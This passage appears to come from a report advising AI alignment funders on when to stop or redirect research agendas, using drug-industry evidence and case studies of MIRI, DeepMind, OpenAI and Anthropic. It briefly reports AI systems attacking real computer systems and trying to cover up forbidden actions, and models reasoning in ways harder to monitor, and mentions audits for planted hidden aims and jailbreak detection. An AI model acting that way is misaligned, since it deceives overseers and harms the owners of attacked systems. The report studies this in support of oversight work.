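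This is good evidence that delay makes companies more committed, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to continue. Companies with delayed projects started fewer new ones, especially for other diseases. But the extra drugs that reached the market showed no statistically significant increase in harmful effects, and delay made a launch more likely among drugs for diseases with few existing treatments. The result about chief executives is the most useful for an alignment funder. The person who chose an agenda should give evidence at the review, and someone else should decide.

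### What companies and funders have tried

AstraZeneca overhauled its research after poor results between 2005 and 2010. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes the company's review of its projects from those years, which produced a framework of five questions about whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The company also tried to reward staff for finding out the truth about a drug rather than for moving it forward. The share of its candidates that made it through phase 3 rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

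The improvement is large, but nobody can say how much of it came from stopping projects sooner. AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets and tested safety, and a company that starts from an unusually bad period is likely to improve anyway. A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more drugs, either. A company with 100 candidates and a 4 percent success rate gets four drugs, and one with 21 candidates and a 19 percent success rate also gets about four, though it spends much less. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that unfamiliar biology would be a better test. Most alignment agendas resemble unfamiliar biology more than they resemble work on well-established targets.

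Eli Lilly gave early decisions about drugs to a separate unit called Chorus, which *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes as small and operationally independent. Chorus takes drugs only as far as the first evidence that they work in people. According to Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008), its 24 staff ask what evidence would most change a drug's chance of reaching the market, then design the smallest trial that would provide it. They work on several drugs at once and never follow one into later development, so they have little to gain from a favourable result.

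For example, Lilly began work on a drug for psychosis in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that hardly any of it reached the brain. The team argued that a tiny amount might be enough and carried on. In 2006 managers gave the drug to the Chorus unit, which showed in seven months that it had no benefit.

By the end of 2007, Chorus had finished assessing seven drugs and recommended four of them for full development. It worked at almost twice the speed of Lilly's usual process and for less than a third of the cost. Pharmafile later reported Lilly's claim that the unit reached decisions about 12 months sooner. Seven drugs are too few to show that its decisions were better as well as faster, and Lilly's managers chose at least some of the drugs it assessed. A company that waits for Chorus before preparing to manufacture a drug will also launch its successes later. Harvard Business Review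 recommends a separate early stage only where most projects fail and the late stage costs at least five times as much per project as the early one. An alignment funder could apply the same test, comparing the cost of a pilot with that of a full team.

Formal reviews alone may achieve nothing. A chemicals company described in the same article introduced staged decisions, rigorous reviews and strict timelines, but its failure rate didn't improve, because skilled advocates always found the numbers they needed. Its productivity rose only after it recruited different people for early work, who cared more about finding the truth than about getting a product to market. This is one company's account, with no comparison group, but it suggests a risk in letting teams choose which results to present. A funder can reduce that risk by choosing the measurements beforehand and asking teams to report all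 of them.

Public funders rarely intervene once they have made a grant. ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research, is an exception. Its staff can abandon a project, or cut or extend its budget and timetable (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020). Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can quickly end a project that isn't progressing, and that the agency should expect more failures than energy programmes that take fewer risks. A high rate of cancelled projects therefore doesn't show that the agency is choosing badly.

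The benefit of this power is hard to separate from that of having able managers with wide freedom to choose projects. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) considers active management important, but warns that projects can fail with it and succeed without it. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies that may still improve rapidly. Alignment seems to fit that description. But ARPA-E's managers need to understand each project well enough to overrule the people doing it, and the few dozen grantmakers in AI safety would struggle to understand every agenda they fund that well.

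### What a rival's failure is worth

A team can also learn that its agenda is in trouble from someone else's results. Krieger measured how much drug companies learn this way, using 10,639 phase 2 projects from 1997 to 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. Two projects shared a technology if their drugs acted on the same biological target in the same way. Krieger compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with others for the same disease that had spent as long in phase 2.

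| The failed rival had | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| The same disease and the same technology | +109% |
| A different disease and the same technology | +17% |
| The same disease and a different technology | No significant change |

Krieger reports a 23 percent increase across all failures with the same technology, although the coefficient in the paper implies about 32 percent. Companies ended an average of 1.2 percent of projects each quarter, so most projects continued even when that rate doubled.

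In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion takeover.

Projects with the same technology might also fail at about the same time because each company gets bad results of its own. Krieger checked this by looking only at projects that were probably too young to have finished their first phase 2 trial, and found much the same pattern. Companies also didn't start dropping projects before the rival's announcement. Companies with phase 3 projects didn't respond to failures in phase 2, which makes sense if they already had better evidence from their own trials.

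Companies are right to treat a rival's failure as only partial evidence. Krieger cites a review of 142 AstraZeneca projects in which about half of the safety failures in human trials came from the drug's intended target, and so might affect any drug with that target. The rest came from side effects elsewhere in the body, which another drug might not have. Companies also end projects for reasons unrelated to science. An analysis cited in Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* (2026) found that terminations of industry phase 2 and 3 trials roughly doubled between 2013 and 2023, and that more late-stage trials ended for business reasons.

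A rival can make a risky project more attractive because its results provide information. Suppose a technology has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and a project that uses a sound technology works 80 percent of the time. The project costs 10 to start and another 25 to finish, and pays 100 if it works. Without a rival, it is worth 5 on average (0.4 × 100 − 35). Now suppose a rival with the same technology gets its result before the second payment is due. If the rival fails, the project's chance of working drops to 13 percent, so the company stops and saves the 25. If the rival succeeds, the chance rises to 80 percent and the company finishes the project. With the rival, the project is worth 12 on average (0.4 × (80 − 25) − 10).

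The rival adds option value because the company can stop sooner. But it also competes for the reward, and in this example the benefit disappears if the rival's success reduces the payoff by more than about 22 percent. In alignment, too, a second working method of the same kind may add little to the first.

Krieger's data fit this account. Companies with more than the median number of rivals on the same technology were about 24 percent more likely to end a project at any given time, which suggests they had been willing to test weaker candidates. They also reacted less to a single failure in another disease, perhaps because they expected more results soon. By a rough estimate, without this learning companies would have ended 129 fewer projects and had 1,683 more quarters of active trials, worth over $2 billion. Krieger can't tell whether the companies were right to stop, and warns that the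 benefit of watching rivals may also draw too many companies into the same area, as happened with TIGIT.

Alignment teams, unlike drug companies, can abandon an agenda quietly, so funders should require any team that stops to publish a short report explaining why. Funders should also list in each stopping rule the outside results that would prompt an earlier review.

### The case for patience

Stopping rules also end good work. Before Chorus, Lilly had abandoned a drug for neurological disorders without testing it in people, because similar drugs had affected patients' vision. Chorus ran several small trials, found no such problem and saw signs that the drug worked. By 2008 it was in late phase 2. Harvard Business Review adds that Prozac was nearly cancelled, and that Xerox dropped projects that later drove the success of two other companies. The evidence on this kind of mistake is mostly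 anecdotal because companies usually never learn that a project they stopped was good, whereas they eventually find out if they continue with a bad one.

In the first worked example, stopping a workable agenda loses 85 percentage points, because the researchers move from certain success to a 15 percent chance. Continuing with an unworkable one loses only 15, so the rule lets an agenda continue even when it is five times as likely to be unworkable as workable. Requiring an agenda to be more likely than not to succeed overlooks the alternative's low chance of success.

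Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's comparison of biologists, described earlier, is the best-known evidence for tolerating early failure, though the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's choice of people may explain part of the result. The institute appointed its investigators for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and gave those it dropped two years of reduced funding. Besides their high-impact papers, these investigators produced more papers that fell short of their own earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. The institute also funds people rather than projects, so its investigators could drop a failing idea without losing their support.

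This is compatible with stopping rules, since the institute does end funding. It waits long enough for later success to outweigh early failures, and it gives people time to leave. The comparison supports setting the first review late and deciding the researchers' future separately from the agenda's, but it doesn't support funding an agenda indefinitely.

How long to wait depends on how quickly a workable agenda would show results. If the work in the first example were slow, so that even a workable agenda would reach the milestone only 40 percent of the time, a miss would leave a 24 percent chance that the agenda is workable. That is well above the threshold, so the team should continue. If the judge expected slow theoretical work to show results as quickly as fast experimental work, the judge would mistake that one miss for a reason to stop.

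A funder can limit the harm from stopping an agenda by mistake if it keeps good records. BioWorld reports that the drug candidate radiprodil failed a phase 2 trial for nerve pain, and that 15 years later, in 2025, a new version was heading for phase 3 with $140 million in new investment. A team that ends an agenda should save its data and code, and write down what discovery would justify reopening it.

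### Two sample rules

These rules are for teams that start in January 2027. The details are invented, and a real funder would need its own estimates.

| Part | Interpretability for finding hidden aims | A theory of agents that modify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Tools that read a model's internals expose hidden aims that questioning the model misses | One mathematical definition can separate agents that keep their goals when they modify themselves from agents that don't |
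| Milestone | Auditors with the tools find at least five of ten planted aims | A definition that gives the right answer in six agreed test cases and survives a month of attempts by two outside theorists to break it |
| Date | December 2027 | June 2028, then December 2029 |
| Threshold | 15% | 5% |
| Judge | An auditor who works on neither interpretability nor a competing method | A mathematician from outside alignment, paid by the funder |
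| Next-best use | Joining a team that works on AI control | Other theoretical work, for which the team is less well prepared |

For the interpretability team, the bar of five comes from the threshold. Suppose auditors without the tools find 40 percent of planted aims, workable tools would raise that to 70 percent, and unworkable ones would make no difference. If the agenda starts with a 30 percent chance of being workable, the result changes that chance as follows:

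| Aims found out of ten | Chance that the agenda is workable |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 6 | 43% |
| 7 | 73% |

Only a result of four or fewer falls below 15 percent. Stopping at that point would end 63 percent of unworkable agendas and 5 percent of workable ones. Requiring seven, the average result for workable tools, would stop about a third of workable agendas. If the team's next-best use were worth 25 percent, the minimum for continuing should rise from five to six. As in any blind audit, some of the other models should have no planted aims.

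The theory team has no comparable series of tests, so its rule relies on two dated milestones and rougher guesses. Suppose the agenda starts with a 10 percent chance of being workable. A workable theory would reach each milestone 40 percent of the time and an unworkable one 10 percent of the time. One miss lowers the chance to 7 percent, and the team continues. A second lowers it to slightly under 5 percent, and the team stops after three years.

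Someone might also refute the theory by proving that no definition can meet the team's requirements, and the funder needn't wait three years to act on that. If such proofs would be published for 20 percent of unworkable theories and, through a mistake or loophole, for 1 percent of workable ones, then publication of one would cut the chance that this theory is workable from 10 percent to under 1 percent. The rule should therefore provide for an immediate review if anyone publishes such a proof, and the funder should pay the two outside theorists to look for one from the first month.

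## Learn from alignment agendas that were dropped or changed

Four well-known alignment teams have dropped or changed an agenda since 2020, and none of them seems to have had a complete stopping rule. Their reasons differed, and only some are evidence about whether the agenda could have worked. When a team stops, a funder should therefore find out why before giving up on the same agenda elsewhere.

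### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed direction several times before it stopped prioritizing technical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) says that Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and that MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, and on new research directions that needed much more engineering from 2017 to 2020.

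In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the engineering work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They published no test results supporting this. People usually give up too late on projects they chose, so the leaders' loss of faith is some evidence against the work. But outsiders can't tell which of its ideas failed, or how.

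MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. Bourgon, its new chief executive, gave two reasons. First, MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Second, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In a poll of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median estimate was nine years until human-level AI, or about 2032. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

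Neither reason shows that agent foundations is unsound. Bourgon wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and this counts against the agenda to some extent. But a funder who expects powerful AI in 2045 could agree with all of this and still fund theory. A long halt, if MIRI achieved one, would also give theorists the time they lack.

One staff member disagreed in a note to the same announcement. This person thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as work on safety standards. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research, though nobody has measured either effect.

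The retreat went further than MIRI first announced. Bourgon had written that MIRI would continue its alignment research programmes. By December 2024, MIRI had a new technical governance team and was doing much less alignment research than before, according to a forum reply to Roko from a member of its communications team. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 5 people in advocacy at MIRI in place of its earlier 10 in agent foundations. The three agent foundations groups still on the list all existed by 2023, so any successor that MIRI's researchers founded later is missing from it.

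### Google DeepMind tests sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published much more of the evidence behind its decision. A language model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a single concept may be spread over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this list from a few active "latents", chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hoped that each latent would match one concept the model uses, so that they could see which concepts were active at any moment. The method became popular for language models in 2023 and within two years had taken up much of the field's effort.

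Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could do a useful task better than simpler tools. The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, even when the prompt contains a jailbreak. They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight and adds up the results.

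They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts to the model Gemma 2, then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks they had never seen. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The team expected the sparse autoencoder to do better on these prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

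Instead, the linear probe gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one about 99.9 percent of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. A detector based on one latent could not even fit the training data. A detector based on about 20 latents worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

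Another check suggested that one cause was the sparse autoencoder throwing away information that mattered most in new situations. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the activity instead of the original, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The sparse autoencoder did help the team find a fault in the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such patterns before the main comparison, and this probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison may therefore understate how useful sparse autoencoders are.

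Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone would not have made them change direction. Other researchers had found similar weaknesses when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the autoencoders' apparent advantages with simple methods, including at finding faults in data. That paper shares two authors with the DeepMind post, so the two are not fully independent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong simple method to compare with.

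One earlier warning came from *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), which estimated that replacing a model's activity at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field did not realise this, partly because papers reported the drop in performance on a scale that made it look small.

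The team had most of what a stopping rule needs. It had a claim (if the method would eventually serve ambitious goals, it should already make something new possible) and a measurable test, but it mentions no threshold or deadline. It said it might return to the method if, for example, there were real progress on the method's main faults. The team stayed together and moved on to comparing versions of a model, studying deliberately deceptive test models and interpreting models that reason at length. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well.

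### What defenders of sparse autoencoders replied

Sam Marks, who led the blind audit described earlier, had never expected sparse autoencoders to reveal everything in a model. In the discussion below the post, Marks argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. For example, Marks and colleagues had used latents to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without the gender-labelled examples that a linear probe would need. A simpler technique later did well on the same task, so Marks became less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but still thought the argument for it was sound. Marks also agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds.

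Another commenter thought the test was unfair because it started with a human concept of harmful intent, and the model's own concept may be slightly different. A sparse autoencoder that found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels, even though the model's concept may better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. Smith and colleagues were also no longer sure that even a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task.

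Later evidence has mostly supported the DeepMind team. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on an artificial problem whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9 percent of those features. Results may differ on real models. Still, a funder has good reason to stop paying for attempts to list every concept this way, but much less reason to stop people using existing sparse autoencoders to look for clues.

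### OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team ended about three years before its four-year plan was due to finish. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

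The team's best-known result came that December. People will one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, so the researchers simulated this by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, to see whether GPT-4 would copy its mistakes. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above the weaker model but short of GPT-4's full ability. This was encouraging, but a future system might have reasons to deceive its supervisors that GPT-4 did not have.

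Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20 percent. Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it.

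The team had a deadline but no published milestones that would have justified stopping after ten months, and nobody involved said its methods had failed. Leike went to Anthropic, where Arb Research lists a scalable alignment team under his name, and Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Arb Research found several other safety teams at OpenAI in 2025, but no named successor to this one. Without a named team or budget, outsiders can't check how much of the original work continues, though OpenAI could argue that alignment researchers have more influence when they work alongside the people who build its products.

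The research continued after the team closed. Arb Research's review for 2025 includes new papers on weak models supervising strong ones, one of which combines the method with debate. Anyone who had taken the closure as evidence against the agenda would have abandoned work that other researchers still found worth pursuing.

### Researchers return to individual neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers had given up on a simpler approach, which was to study a model's neurons directly. A *neuron* is one of a model's basic units, and it outputs a single number at a time. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a model with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders were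 a way to separate those concepts so that researchers could interpret them.

Early results on interpreting neurons in language models looked hopeless. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small model, and the typical one scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any idea of what it did. An OpenAI project that Nick Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

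In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained the early image model with ordinary design improvements, keeping the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent of those in the new version were. The old design and weak tools had apparently made the neurons seem harder to interpret than they needed to be.

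Cammarata's team examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. They estimated that about 90 percent of these outputs had one main function and another 7 percent had two related ones. They did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Many apparently unrelated functions had developed from one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one function. The 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and measures.

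Other researchers had been moving the same way. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which weakened one of the main reasons for training a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activity in one model, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

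Anthropic published its own test that month. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" for both. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most of a model's layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had found, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

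The revival already has critics. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had taken their figure for weak activity from a single model, and repeated the test on 23 models. Within each of four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9 percent limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons in total, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each word or part of a word, and someone trying to follow its reasoning would have far more to read. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) added that nobody outside the leading companies knows how well the methods work on those companies' private models, though some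 of the work probably carries over.

Neurons share some of the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Judged by that comparison alone, neurons would fail too. But they are already part of the model, so they need no extra training. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour.

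It was reasonable to stop working on neurons in 2023, but not to conclude that they were unreadable. To take invented numbers, suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that neurons were readable, and that the tools of the time would give a bad result 90 percent of the time if they were and 99 percent if they weren't. A bad result should then have lowered the 50 percent only to 48. If the tools had given a bad result only 20 percent of the time when neurons were readable, it should have fallen to 17. Before ending an agenda, a judge should therefore ask how likely the same bad result would be if the idea were right and the tools were poor. Smith and colleagues made a similar point about sparse autoencoders, where they found it extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones.

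### Anthropic's interpretability team changes its priorities

An agenda doesn't always gain researchers when its prospects improve. On December 3, 2026, within weeks of the new results on neurons, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted to research with nearer-term uses. The team now concentrates on catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

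Lindsey's reasons include new demands on the team. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, developers will need to look inside models to catch what they used to catch by reading. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

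The team stayed in interpretability and kept its specialist skills, so the change probably lost much less than closing the team would have. But fewer people now work on the complete understanding it once aimed for, just as Cammarata argues that this goal may be easier to reach than anyone thought. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. A funder should not treat the two decisions as independent evidence against the older goal, because researchers at the two companies read each other's work. Since both teams now do practical work, someone outside the companies may add more by studying whole models neuron by neuron.

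### Four reasons for stopping

Most of these teams had more than one reason to stop, but the main ones were different.

| What the team gave up or cut back | When it changed | Main reason | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's engineering-heavy research | 2020 | Its leaders lost hope in the method | MIRI looked for other plans |
| MIRI's focus on technical research | 2023 to 2024 | Too little time, and policy looked more promising | The technical team shrank and new policy teams formed |
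| Google DeepMind's basic research on sparse autoencoders | 2025 | Poor test results | They stayed in interpretability |
| OpenAI's Superalignment programme | 2024 | It lost its leaders and, by Leike's account, enough support | Some left and others joined different OpenAI teams |
| Anthropic's focus on understanding models completely | 2026 | More urgent uses for interpretability | They stayed in interpretability |

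Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 20 percent chance of working, and a team elsewhere stops work on it. If the team stopped because of a bad test result, and such a result is 30 percent likely when an agenda is workable and 80 percent likely when it isn't, the funder's estimate should fall to about 9 percent. If the team's sponsor withdrew for unrelated reasons, the estimate should stay at 20 percent, and the funder may even want to hire the newly available researchers.

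When a team drops an agenda because it expects powerful AI soon, the funder should use its own forecast, not the team's. If the team thinks a method has a 10 percent chance of being ready in time, the funder thinks the chance is 50 percent, and they agree about everything else, the agenda is worth five times as much to the funder as to the team. When a team leaves for work it considers better, that judgment applies only to its own members. MIRI had years of practice at arguing about extinction in public, so policy work may have suited it better than it would suit a group of young mathematicians.

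Negative results also differ in how broadly they apply. DeepMind's results apply to sparse autoencoders and related techniques, but they are only weak evidence against interpretability as a whole. Linear probes, which also read a model's internal activity, did extremely well in the same test and beat sparse autoencoders. A funder who responded by cutting all interpretability research would have cut the more successful method too.

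### Results that nobody wrote down

MIRI's engineering work left the poorest public record. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless there was a reason to publish them, partly for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. When the work ended, outsiders learned that it had largely failed but not what the researchers had tried. If there is a 20 percent chance that another team of five will later spend a year on the same dead end, the expected loss is one person-year, far more than a short report would take to write. If the details were dangerous, MIRI could have shown the report privately to people starting similar work.

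The Superalignment team published papers, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any assessment of the team's progress towards its four-year goal. Another group that wants to build an automated alignment researcher can read the papers, but it can't learn which parts of the plan the team found hardest or how much computing power those parts needed.

Useful results can also go unnoticed inside longer papers. One commenter on the DeepMind post had found in a 2023 fellowship project that linear probes were very good at classification, though they mostly relied on accidental patterns. The finding appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and the commenter regretted not publishing it separately. Sparse autoencoders were just becoming popular, but the project didn't compare them with linear probes. A prominent comparison in 2023 might have made some of the later work unnecessary.

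Smith and colleagues avoided this by posting results they didn't think suitable for a paper, including the jailbreaks they used and the variations that made no difference. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also corrected an earlier post of theirs, saying that their results had become substantially more negative.

The case against neurons might have looked weaker much sooner if researchers had recorded what they failed to find. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over neurons that detect dogs. It became a standard example of how models pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now says it was the only example the two of them ever showed or that Cammarata ever saw, and knows of no one who has published a second. Anyone who looked for another and found nothing had little reason to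 publish that.

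## Move people from one agenda to another

Researchers lose skills and knowledge when they change agendas, which Kitcher's model leaves out by letting a planner switch them freely between methods. Some of their old skills stop being useful, and they may lack the new ones they need. For example, someone who trains probes on a model's internals may never have written a proof. They also lose tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which results to distrust, which is hard to pick up except by working beside someone who has it. They therefore need a mentor in the new agenda, and they may leave behind colleagues who made them productive. Some don't want to move, and they would probably do worse research on a question that bores them.

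### The best person for a job may be needed elsewhere

Suppose a company has two researchers to fill two posts, one in interpretability and one in debate. The numbers show how many results each researcher would produce in a year, assuming all results are equally useful.

| | Interpretability | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 |

Ana is better than Ben at both debate and interpretability, and debate is her stronger area. But if Ana takes debate, Ben has to take interpretability, and they produce 7 results between them. If they swap, they produce 10. If each splits their time equally between the two agendas, they produce 8.5, before counting the time lost to switching. Ana should therefore work only on interpretability.

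Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Ana is five times as productive as Ben at interpretability but only 1.2 times as productive at debate, so her advantage is greatest in interpretability. The result depends on each agenda having only one post. If the company could put both people on debate without them getting in each other's way, they would produce 11. Comparative advantage matters most when a safe system needs both agendas, or when the second person on an agenda adds much less than the first.

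### What researchers lose when they change topic

*The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025 by Ryan Hill and colleagues, measured this loss across science using millions of papers and patents. It scored each new paper by how much the journals in its references differed from those its authors had cited in earlier work, from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). Among papers with the lowest scores, 7.4 percent were in the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of papers with the highest scores.

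That is a fall of 70 percent. The fourth researcher in the opening example would add twice as much to debate as to interpretability, so a move that halved their productivity would cancel the advantage. However, few moves within alignment are as large as the largest in Hill's data. Someone who goes from interpretability to AI control still cites papers from much the same machine learning conferences, so the move would be very small by Hill's measure.

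Citations are also an imperfect measure of what researchers lose by moving. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, praises the data but suggests other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences. The reviewer also thought the paper gave too little attention to the benefits of pivoting.

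People who change topic may also differ from those who stay. If they move because their work is going badly, their next papers might have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at researchers whom outside events, including the Covid-19 pandemic, had pushed or pulled into new areas, and found a substantial penalty for them too.

University admissions show both effects. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large public university, of which 38.5 percent were for a subject outside the applicant's previous training. Applicants who wanted to move furthest had slightly lower undergraduate grades. The average admission rate was 15 percent, and the average pivoter's chance of admission was 1.05 percentage points lower than that of other applicants to the same programme in the same year.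 The gap was 0.80 points after allowing for grades, test scores, research experience and other differences. Selection on those measures therefore seems to explain about a quarter of the gap, although the 0.80 figure comes from fewer applications.

The pivoters who enrolled took longer to graduate, but they published and were cited about as much as other students. The university had already turned away the pivoters it found least convincing, which may hide some of the harm. Even so, changing subject seems to reduce beginners' output much less than that of established researchers. This supports filling a neglected agenda mainly with newcomers, and asking experienced people to move when the agenda has nobody to lead it.

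A contact in the new field may help. The admissions penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender who had published in the target subject. This difference was statistically significant on two measures of distance, but not on the main one. Having such a recommender may also indicate that the applicant had already worked in the new field.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's direction

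*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded when the NIH set money aside for particular topics. The agency had to offer about four times as much expected funding to make a scientist willing to move one standard deviation further from their past work. An earlier version's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small".

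An example in the appendix shows how small a move this is. A virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a closely related next project, and a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. Myers estimates that the virologist would want four times the expected funding to choose that project over the dengue trial.

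The money needed to move a researcher to another agenda has to cover equipment, learning and the researcher's personal taste. Most alignment researchers don't need laboratory equipment, a single piece of which often costs more than $100,000, so they may be cheaper to redirect. But top salaries in the field are already around $500,000, and no funder can quadruple those for many people.

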